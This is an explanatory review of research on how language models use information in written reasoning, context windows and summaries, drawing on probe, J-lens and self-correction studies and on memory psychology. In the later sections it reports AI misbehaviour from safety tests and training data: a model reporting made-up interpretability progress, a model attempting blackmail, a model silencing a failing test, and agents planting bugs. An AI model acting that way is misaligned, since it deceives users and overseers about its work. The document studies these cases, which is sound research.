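The difference probably arose partly because the removal procedure spared the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to write next. Suppose a problem requires multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 5. When the model writes "3 × 4 = ", the likely next token is "12", so the procedure leaves the vector for "12" in place. When the model has to give the final answer immediately, "12" is unlikely to be among the top ten, so the procedure can remove its vector.

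The advantage of writing doesn't depend entirely on this, though. Once the model has written "12", the number enters the first layer as input, below the layers where the removal happens. The result only has to stay in the activations until the model writes it.

It is less clear what the removal deleted when the model answered directly. It may have been something other than the numbers, such as which operation comes next, since J-lens swaps of number words had failed.

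Writing many tokens doesn't protect a model by itself, either. The same removal badly damaged translations, summaries and sonnets. Although a sonnet is long, its text doesn't include the poet's plan for the next rhyme.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model can also continue writing its reasoning long after it could have answered. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut off reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) at many points. They tried to predict from the part before each cut which of four options the model would eventually choose.

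The researchers first tried linear probes on single tokens, which did little better than chance, probably because most tokens in a long text don't encode the answer. They then trained a second kind of probe, which learns which tokens matter, combines their activations and gives each answer option a probability. The training data was model reasoning about MMLU exam questions, with each piece of reasoning cut off at a random point. They tested the probe on 528 other MMLU questions and on 157 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

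They compared the probe with two other methods. In forced answering, they interrupted the model and made it choose an option immediately. In the other, they gave the model's text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the option chosen in the text, if any.

On MMLU, both the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it:

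| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is strong in DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker in GPT-OSS. The probe was less accurate at the start in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it began near chance in the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Models that know more can apparently settle on an answer sooner.

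The probe can't have succeeded just by detecting that a question was easy, because it had to predict the specific option, and that varies among easy questions. Difficulty still affects the result, because the model's first guess on an easy question is usually also its final answer, so a probe that reads the first guess will seem to have read a final decision.

### Theatre or checking

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU "performative" because the text reads as deliberation about something the model has already decided. On one question, about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

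But under forced answering, the model gave its answer as soon as the researchers asked for it, which counts against the suggestion that it was hiding the answer. The answer was deployable, in the sense used earlier, for a request to answer now, and the ordinary prompt didn't include that request.

The text may also be a real check that usually changes nothing. A person who is 90% sure of an answer can still have good reason to go through the alternatives. In another example, the model had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. After the model had gone through each option, the probe favoured the Python 2 answer with 90% confidence. The text would have looked like theatre until step 38, when the model identified the difference between the two versions and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

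Such changes of direction are rarer when the model is confident. In 215 of 522 MMLU texts by DeepSeek-R1, the probe started at 90% or higher and stayed there. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in these texts and 4.5% in the others. The paper's abstract says that they occur "almost exclusively" in texts where the probe shows large shifts, but a rate little more than twice as high doesn't support a claim that strong.

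The researchers also tested whether reconsiderations in the text were linked to shifts in the probe's output. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations appeared twice as often soon after a shift as at other times. For GPT-OSS, they seemed to come before the shift. The pattern also varied with how many steps the researchers counted as "soon after", so it isn't clear whether written reconsiderations reflect a change that has already happened inside the model or help to cause it.

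Software can use early answers to cut reasoning short. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reaches 95% confidence on MMLU saves 68% of the tokens and keeps 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saves half the tokens, also at 97%. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, presumably for different thresholds. At 97% of the original accuracy, a model that got 90 of 100 questions right would now get about 87. The probe can only output one of four letters, so an open question would need another way to extract the answer.

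### Knowing that an answer is right

On maths and logic problems, a reasoning model often reaches an answer, rechecks it and tries again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. The probe was highly accurate, often even before the model had finished writing the answer. Stopping the model when the probe predicted that an answer was correct cut token use by 24% without lowering performance. The researchers conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information.

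A probe for correctness may mostly detect how hard the question is, as the experiment by Ashuach and colleagues suggests. This objection applies much less to a probe for an option letter. The saved tokens don't rule it out, because a probe that detected only which problems were easy could also save many tokens with little loss of accuracy. It would accept the first answer to an easy problem and let the model keep working on a hard one.

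Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would separate the two, for example in a text where the model first arrives at 48 and later at 24.

Writing down the right result doesn't always lead a model to give it as the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24. The model derived 24 repeatedly in its reasoning but kept writing 48, with growing frustration in the text, and gave 48 as its final answer. The error didn't occur because the model computed the result in too late a layer to use it, since it had already written the correct number several times.

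### Steps the answer depends on

If much of a reasoning text is checking or repetition, some of it should be removable. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) investigated which steps a correct answer requires. The study used two sets of maths problems and five open models with up to 20 billion parameters. It kept only problems that a model solved with written reasoning but failed at least four times out of five without it.

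They first cut each text at the earliest point from which the model could reliably give the right answer, and removed any step that revealed the answer by itself. They then tried removing the remaining steps one at a time. They kept a removal if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text was still something the model might plausibly have written.

The order of removal affects how much can go, so they tried three:

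| How the researchers chose what to remove first | Share of steps left at the end |
|---|---|
| Steps with the least influence on later steps, measured inside the model | 18–31% |
| Random order | 22–33% |
| Steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged least important | 31–43% |

The internal measure did slightly better than random order in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem set. Gemini, which had read the text, did worse than random order in all ten.

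The researchers then trained a probe to distinguish necessary steps from removable ones. It used the activations from all layers at a single step, so it had no access to later text. It was right at least 80% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini reached at most 60% on the same task, even with the full context.

Comparing a trained probe with an untrained judge is a little unfair, since the probe saw many labelled examples. The researchers also left out the steps they removed only in the last stage, which were probably the hardest to classify. But other classifiers they trained on the text did worse than the probe, as did a regression on surface features such as a step's length, position and share of numbers. When the model read a step without the problem or the earlier reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points.

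Problem difficulty can't explain much of this result, because important and removable steps occur in the same solution. The researchers also tested whether the information was present only in the activations of the model that wrote the text. They had a second model read the text and trained the probe on that model's activations instead, and the probe was about as accurate.

Any capable model can apparently work out a step's importance by reading the problem and the steps so far, so this information isn't exclusive to the first model's activations. That doesn't mean the model can state it. Gemini had the same text and mostly failed, and it would be interesting to know whether a probe on Gemini's own activations would succeed.

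This information can be decoded, but nobody has yet shown that the models use it. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps from the text, but they didn't change the encoded importance of a step to see whether the model then relied on that step more or less.

### Mistakes that stay on the page

A longer text gives a model more serial steps and also more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

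H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point allows a task ten times as long.

To see how real models compare, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the previous total is always in the text the model can read.

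Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when they had to write each total without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but accuracy fell as the task went on.

The models were making new mistakes more often. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had written before, so one wrong total did not make later turns count as wrong.

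The researchers suspected that the model's earlier mistakes were lowering its accuracy. To test this, they replaced its previous answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone lowered accuracy somewhat. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no less affected.

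Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the way it began, so a text full of mistakes leads to more mistakes. The models may also have treated the wrong totals as evidence that the task was not addition. Either way, the text carried forward more than the running total, because past answers also influenced how the models did the next sum.

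Models that reason before answering didn't show this effect, and they could do far more in a single turn. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed to add even four numbers in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These results are from September 2025, and newer models can probably go further.

Writing keeps values exact, an advantage that the bandwidth comparison leaves out. If a model writes down a total of 46, it can read exactly 46 at every later step, whereas a value it carries only in its activations can change or lose precision. But a wrong total persists in the same way, and a model that doesn't check its work will rely on it.

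### What a summary leaves behind

A long conversation or reasoning text eventually fills the context window. A common solution is to have the model write a summary, delete the original from the context and continue from the summary.

If a 2,000-token summary replaces a 128,000-token conversation, Llama-3-70B's cache shrinks from 42 gigabytes to about 0.66 gigabytes. The summary conveys at most 34,000 bits. The model loses everything else it had encoded about the conversation, including conclusions it had reached in its activations but never written down.

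Deleting only the cache loses no information if the software keeps the text. The cache depends only on the tokens and the model's weights, so the model can rebuild it by processing the same tokens again, which takes time and may introduce small rounding differences. If the software replaces the text with a summary, or keeps the conversation but removes the reasoning that the model wrote between its replies, the model can recompute only what follows from the remaining text.

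This loss may be small for many purposes. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps from models' written reasoning, which also removed everything the models had encoded at those steps. With about a quarter of the steps left, the models still solved the problems at least four times out of five. But the researchers tested each removal against the known answer to a known question, and a model summarising a conversation may not know which details later questions will require.

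Suppose the summary says that eight guests are coming, that Ruth can't eat tree nuts and that the host prefers white wine. The model never wrote that romesco is unsuitable, but it can work this out again because the allergy is in the summary and romesco's ingredients are in its weights. It may do better than before, since it now has to attend to only 2,000 tokens instead of 128,000. If the summary says only that the group discussed the guests and the seating, the model can't recover the allergy.

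A summary can also reduce self-conditioning by leaving out a long record of mistakes. In the adding task, the model would need only the current total and the list of words. But if that total is wrong, the summary omits the evidence the model would need to find the error.

Notes that a model writes as it reads have the same limits, but they let it choose what to keep throughout the conversation. For example, it could write "Ruth: no tree nuts" when it reads the sentence that first mentions her. If it also wrote "so no romesco, pesto or marzipan", later layers wouldn't have to infer that she can't eat those foods, and the warning would be easier to find in a search.

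A developer could measure what a summary loses by asking a model the same questions with the full conversation, with the summary, and with the summary plus a list of every relevant fact it omitted. If the list restores the score, the summary left out facts the model needed. If the score stays low, the model had probably relied on something harder to list, such as the order of events or a conclusion that took many steps to reach.

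Compressing the cache avoids having to put its contents into words. One method stores each number less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the cache to about a quarter of its size and keeps an entry for every position, so the record of the allergy may lose precision but doesn't disappear. Another method deletes the entries of tokens that have received little attention so far. This works well if the model keeps needing the same parts of a text. But the method would first delete a sentence that nobody has referred to since the beginning, so Ruth's allergy could be gone by the time someone asks for a sauce.

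## Using information without being asked for it

The model may fail to account for Ruth's allergy if the user only asks for a romesco recipe, even when the allergy is still in the cache or the summary.

### Removing only the cue

To measure this failure, a researcher needs two prompts that contain the same information and set the same task, and differ only in whether something points the model towards the information. For example, both prompts could ask for the recipe, and one could add "Please check that everyone can eat it." This sentence mentions neither Ruth nor nuts, so attention has few words to match. Asking "What is Ruth allergic to?" would be a poor comparison because answering it is easier than writing a suitable recipe.

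The version without the cue should include a neutral sentence of similar length, because extra tokens alone can improve a model's answers, as the filler experiments showed. The researcher also needs conversations in which nobody has an allergy. Some models may warn about nuts in any romesco recipe, and the cue may make them more cautious even without a reason. With invented numbers, the share of replies that warn about nuts or leave them out might look like this:

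| Conversation | No cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is allergic to nuts | 40% | 95% |
| Nobody has an allergy | 15% | 25% |

The allergy raises the share by 25 points without the cue and by 70 points with it. The 45-point difference measures how much the model depends on the cue to use the allergy. Comparing only 40% with 95% would give 55 points, but 10 of those come from general caution.

### Using a property and naming it

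A cue can change what appears in the J-space even when the model uses the information either way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this by putting one of two questions before the same short passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to either predict the next word, which depended on a property of the text such as its tense, or name that property. The researchers applied the J-lens at every token of the passage and counted the positions where the property's name was among the top ten words.

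When the model was asked for the next word of a passage that led up to an adjective, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens lists. When it was asked what part of speech the next word would be, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared at three positions. With another passage, "past" appeared only when the question was about when the events took place. Four more passages, testing properties such as British spelling and tone, gave similar results. The predicted words fitted the property every time, such as "colour" after British spellings.

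The passage was identical in both cases, so the question must have caused the difference. The model evidently used the property both times, but the property's name entered the J-space mainly when the model had to state it, much as in the line-length experiment. Because the two questions set different tasks, the test can't show whether a cue helps a model do the same task better.

The question also came before the passage, so the model could label the property while reading. In the dinner conversation, the request for a recipe comes long after the mention of Ruth's allergy, so the model has to mark the allergy as important on first reading or work out its relevance at later positions.

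Models sometimes assess information before anyone asks about it. In another of the paper's examples, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says that all the pain is gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the J-lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the word "is", before the user made any request. When the dose was 1,000 mg, it listed "safe" and "maximum". In the base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, it listed words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Gurnee and colleagues found the same contrast across ten prompts in which users innocently described hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator.

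Training a model as an assistant therefore seems to make it assess some information earlier. But the two models gave similar replies, so the base model could apparently use the same information without assessing it early. The overdose is also an easier case than Ruth's allergy, because it is alarming by itself, while the allergy matters only once someone suggests a dish with nuts.

### Errors that models correct for the user

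A model may correct a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this by putting identical errors in both places. In one example, the user asked for 1 + 1, and a statement that the answer is 3 was placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model corrected the statement in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the statement, it ended the reply there.

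Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model does so after 80% of the user's errors but 20% of its own, its blind spot is 75%.

The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with inserted errors, and 448 maths solutions containing real mistakes by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason in writing first. It was 62.8% on tasks outside maths, such as logic and keeping track of objects. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

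The models had the information to correct many of these errors, because they did so when the errors were in the user's message. They may have failed to correct the same errors in their own output because the errors were their own, or because nothing required them to continue. A user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has just written "The answer is 3" can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two explanations.

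This problem also makes it hard to tell whether a newer model has improved. When Gurnee and colleagues forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin a reply with an error, such as a wrong capital city, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. In nearly all other cases it corrected itself or ended its turn, but ending the turn leaves the error uncorrected.

The 64.5% blind spot was also measured on errors that somebody else had put into the models' replies. Tsui ran another test on mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Many were probably too hard for the models, since they had already escaped correction once. The figure is a lower bound on how many the models could have caught, but it suggests that presenting errors as somebody else's would fix only a modest share of real mistakes.

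### What "Wait" adds

A single word can have a large effect on the inserted errors. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, compared with related models that reason in writing:

| Model | No cue | With "Wait" | Related reasoning model |
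|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

"Wait" doesn't contain the right answer, so the model has to supply it. But the word does suggest that something is wrong, and it keeps the model from stopping. Every reply in these tests contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The bottom row of the romesco table measures that kind of false alarm.

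Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to their training data. In several datasets used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words like "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared on maths problems even though more than 98% of the examples were not about maths, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematical facts.

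Tsui also changed the activations directly. The residual stream at the last token of each error differed depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply, and Tsui averaged this difference over many problems to get a single direction. Shifting the activations along it, towards the values for a user's message, made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B correct more of the errors in their own replies. Shifts of the same size in a random direction generally did not.

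An average over many problems can't contain the answer to each one, so the models must have had the information needed for these corrections. But the method is fragile. At the highest strength, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%, and it sometimes wrote the formatting that marks the start of a new reply.

"Wait" seems to work differently, since it helped both models substantially but barely moved the activations along this direction. A model can therefore fail to correct an error for more than one reason, and the success of a cue doesn't show which one applied.

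### Questions with something missing

Reasoning models may handle errors well but missing information badly. Suppose a problem says that a baker sells 12 cakes a day and asks how much she earns in a week, but gives no price. The model should point out that the price is missing. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models often noticed such gaps early but hesitated to commit to that judgment. They kept returning to the question and guessing what the user had meant, and their responses were two to four times as long as for well-defined questions. Models without written reasoning gave shorter responses and quickly identified the gap.

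In these failures, the model has already detected the problem but doesn't act on it, much as Claude Opus 4.6 derived 24 in the geometry problem and answered 48. A missing cue therefore doesn't explain the failures. A possible cause is that developers train reasoning models mostly on problems that have an answer. Such training would reward a model for reconsidering a wrong result but give it little practice at concluding that a problem has no answer.

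In other cases, the model may not notice that something is missing. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) describes prompts that gave DeepSeek-R1 some facts but no goal. The model invented a goal in the first paragraph of its reasoning and then solved the invented problem. When a premise was missing, it tried to supply it instead of asking the user. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

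Both papers are from 2025, and current reasoning models may behave differently. A researcher could test current models by giving them each incomplete question twice, once unchanged and once with a request to check first that it contains everything needed. The test would also need complete questions, because otherwise a model that always asks for more information would get a perfect score.

### Information that affects a reply without appearing in it

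A model may use information that its reply doesn't mention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an example from a safety test of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent, another AI system playing the user, told the model to search for whatever it was curious about. The model searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models.

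Opus 4.5 didn't mention any of this in its reply and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability. Inside the fabricated text, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection", "false" and "fraud". The model had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it through the search results, although its reply read as if it had overlooked them. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the J-lens listed words such as "transparency" and "honest".

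Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this recognition led the model to leave the results out. That is plausible, but they only read the activations here and didn't change them, so the model could have ignored the results for another reason and registered separately that they were fake. The blackmail scenario provides stronger evidence that silent recognition can affect behaviour, because removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space made the model attempt blackmail in some runs.

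Sometimes the output itself shows that the model used information it didn't mention. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a calculator tool returned 492 when the correct result was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The tool had supplied the wrong number, so the right one must have come from the model. The J-lens listed "secret" just after the tool's output.

Similarly, in the dinner example, if the user asks for a sauce and the model suggests chimichurri, which normally contains no nuts, it may have taken Ruth's allergy into account or simply picked a popular sauce. Counting how often replies mention the allergy would miss cases where the model used that information without mentioning it. A researcher could instead compare how often the model suggests sauces with nuts in conversations with and without the allergy. The model may still need to explain its choice, because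 the user might otherwise add almonds to the chimichurri.

### Training on reflections that nobody requests

A user can add a reminder to every request, but must anticipate what the model may overlook. Gurnee and colleagues tried to train a model to need no reminder. They thought that if a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should also change what it does when nobody asks. They called the method counterfactual reflection training and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5.

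The researchers had the model work on 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, interrupted each one at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. In one example, the model had changed a program to silence a failing test, and its answer described the change as deceptive.

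Finally, they removed the principles and trained the model to produce the same reflection without them. They trained it only on the words of the reflection, so it never practised behaving better in the task.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In the first test, they gave it 27 long transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead, and asked it to write a short progress summary. In the second, they used 100 role descriptions containing hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another language model graded the replies from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for open deception.

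To check whether the training worked through the J-space, the researchers looked for words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent there. They removed the J-lens vectors for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Dishonesty score (lower is better) | Planted bugs | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
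| Original model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing the vectors reversed most of the improvement on planted bugs but left the original model's score unchanged. Most of that improvement therefore seems to depend on concepts that the training made more active.

The chosen vectors account for only about a quarter of the trained model's improvement on hidden instructions, judging by its lead over the original model. The trained model scored 0.33 lower (better) than the original when both were intact, and 0.25 lower when the vectors were removed from both. Removing the vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18, undoing about half of its improvement, but it also raised the original model's score by 0.10, so some of the increase was probably general damage.

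The test with planted bugs is also fairly similar to the training. In both, the model sees a partly finished task and is then asked to write about it, so the request for a progress summary may have acted as a mild cue to reflect. The test with hidden instructions better shows whether the effect carries over to different situations, and the training still lowered the score on that test.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and both tests measure honesty. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how widely the method works, or whether it can teach anything more specific than considering ethical principles. Using Ruth's allergy is a different problem, because the model has to retrieve a particular fact instead of applying a general principle. To try the method on such facts, researchers could stop conversations just after a request for a recipe and ask the model which facts it knows about the guests matter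 for the dish. They could train the model only on its answers, then request other recipes without asking that question and count how many contain something a guest can't eat.

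## Whether psychological accounts of memory help measurement

People also fail to use things they know until something reminds them, and psychologists have long studied this. They couldn't observe memories directly, so they designed tests to distinguish what a person had lost from what the person couldn't recall at that moment. Researchers have given versions of these tests to language models. It is less clear whether the theories behind the tests also apply to models, since a transformer stores the past very differently from a brain.

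### Available and accessible words

In *Availability versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966), Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone gave high-school students lists of up to 48 words to learn, along with the category each word belonged to, such as weapons or animals. Some students then wrote down every word they could remember, while others did so on a sheet that listed the categories. When each of the 48 words came from a different category, students recalled about 16 words without the category names and about 36 with them.

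The two groups learned the list in the same way, so the students without the category names must have stored many words they couldn't recall. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. Category names also make guessing easier, but guessing is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 words. When a category contained several words, its name mostly helped students who would otherwise have missed the whole category. Once students remembered a category, they recalled about as many of its words without the name as with it.

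This comparison between free and cued recall works well for facts in a model's weights. Calderon and colleagues used a version of it to test whether a model could supply a fact after reading the passage that led up to it. The comparison is less useful for text in the context, because a model can usually repeat a 48-word list without help, so a cue can't improve its recall. It is useful again when the task doesn't tell the model to recall anything, as with the request for a romesco recipe.

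Tulving and Pearlstone inferred that a word was "available" because students could produce it with help, so the students' own memory must have been able to retrieve it. "Decodable" means something different, because a probe can find information that no prompt would get the model to use.

### A random row of letters

Cues can also show how much a person holds in total. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), George Sperling showed people twelve letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for all of them, which psychologists call whole report, people named only four or five. In other trials he asked for a partial report. A high, medium or low tone, played just after the letters vanished, told people which row to name, and they got about three of its four letters right. They couldn't know in advance which row he would choose, so they must have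 had about three quarters of every row:

3/4 × 12 letters = 9 letters

This is about twice what they managed in whole report. The advantage almost disappeared when the tone came a second later, so people seem to have lost many of the letters while they were still naming the others.

A researcher could test a model in the same way by listing the dietary restrictions of 40 guests and then asking about either four random guests or all 40. If the model gets 90% right for four guests but only 50% for all 40, it probably had access to about 36 restrictions and lost many of them while producing the long answer. The question has to come after the list, because a model given the question first can process the four relevant restrictions differently as it reads. A delay before the question should reduce accuracy less than it did in Sperling's experiment, because entries in the key-value cache don't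 fade.

### Counting what a model holds at once

In their 1974 chapter *Working Memory*, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to keep six digits in mind while judging whether sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" correctly described a pair of letters. Six digits is close to the most many people can hold. If reasoning depended on the same small store, people should have failed at it, but they mostly slowed down and still answered correctly. Baddeley and Hitch proposed a central controller with separate stores for speech and visual material. Their method, the dual task, tests whether two activities compete for the same resource.

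Nelson Cowan explains short-term memory without separate stores. In his account, part of long-term memory is active at any moment, and a still smaller part is in the focus of attention. *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) estimates that the focus holds about four chunks. A chunk is anything a person handles as a unit, so the letters F, B and I are one chunk to anyone who knows the agency.

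Cowan's account fits a transformer fairly naturally. The weights and the cache would be long-term memory, the information that attention has brought to the current position would be the active part of that memory, and the J-space would be the focus of attention. Baddeley and Hitch's separate stores have no obvious counterpart, because everything at a position shares one residual stream.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments of both kinds. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once by adding vectors to a reconstruction of an activation until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would. But several vectors can describe the same thing, so they also had the model read lists of 80 words. They applied the J-lens at each comma and counted a word from the list as present if it ranked among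 the top 25 tokens in any of the middle layers.

| What is counted | Number present at once |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors active above chance in one layer | About 25 |
| Unrelated list words, across all the middle layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated list words in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| List words from one category, across all the middle layers | Nearly all 80 |

The last figure overstates how much the model remembers, because it includes words that the model hadn't read yet. After the model had read only "shark", the J-lens listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The model was representing a category, which made all its members prominent.

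The lists also show that words leave the J-space because new content displaces them, not because more tokens have passed. When eight animals were followed by colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals. In lists made of 20-word blocks, each from one category, words often stayed in the J-space long after the model had read them, but disappeared soon after the category changed.

In their commentary on this research, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare these numbers with the three or four slots that most researchers estimate for human working memory. They consider 25 too high because many of the concepts are redundant, and suggest that the J-space may hold something closer to a single "state of mind". In the other commentary, Butlin and colleagues worry that the count may be too low, because the J-lens misses concepts that have no single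 token. Both errors could occur in the same activation, which makes it hard to compare any of the numbers with Cowan's four.

Even a perfect count would not measure how much the model can remember. After 80 unrelated words, about six are in the J-space, but attention can still fetch the others from the cache. Ruth's allergy could be missing from the J-space throughout a long discussion of wine and return as soon as someone asks about the allergy.

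### Two tasks at once

For the dual task, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. Sometimes it had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, and sometimes it had to think about citrus fruits and silently work out 3² − 2.

The two concepts barely interfered with each other. At tokens where one was among the top ten in the J-lens list, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they were independent. A concept and the computed answer appeared together at a token only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. In one example, citrus fruits were prominent at one part of a copied word and the answer at the next, as if the model were alternating between them.

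The answer was also less likely to appear at all when the model had to think about a concept as well as do the arithmetic. It reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the arithmetic was the only extra task. The paper's main text says the model has difficulty with the arithmetic when it has both tasks, while its appendix calls the overall effect small. Dehaene and Naccache describe a moderate loss of performance.

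But 95% and 72% measure how often the answer appeared in the J-lens lists, not how often the model got the sum right. The model may have worked out the answer without using the directions that the J-lens associates with number words, especially since swapping those directions did not change its answers in other tests. Researchers could test this by asking for the answer afterwards and blocking attention from that question to the problem, so that the answer would have to come from what the model computed while it copied the sentence. Without the block, the model could look back at the problem and solve it after being asked.

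Baddeley and Hitch could also measure response time, where most of the impairment appeared. A model always uses the same number of layers for each token, so it can't spend more layers on a harder one. The nearest equivalent to a slower response would be an answer that appears at a later layer or a later token, and this is worth measuring.

### Old values that return

Someone who parks in the same garage every day may walk to yesterday's space instead of today's. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts the recall of later information. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested for it by having a model read a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". Each of the 46 categories, or keys, received between 3 and 400 values, with each new value replacing the previous one. The pairs for different keys were mixed together,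 and the model had to give the last value of each key.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log(updates per key)

On such a line, accuracy falls by as many points between 10 and 20 updates as between 200 and 400. The larger models started at 100%. At 400 updates, models in the largest of four size classes were still relatively accurate, but all but one in the next class had fallen to zero. When there were few updates, most wrong answers were values the same key had held just before its last one. With more updates, the wrong answers were values from earlier in the text, and eventually many were values that had never appeared in it.

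Across 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference (p = 0.005), but context window length did not (p = 0.886). Together, the two explained only 26% of the variation in resistance, so other differences between the models must matter a great deal.

More updates also make the text longer, which could cause attention dilution. To control for this, Wang and Sun kept the stream fixed and changed only how many of the 46 keys the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two keys but scored below 5% with all 46, so length can't be the whole explanation. But this control keeps the number of old values per key constant, so it doesn't isolate interference either. A better control would hold the length constant and vary how many of the key-value pairs belong to the keys in the question.

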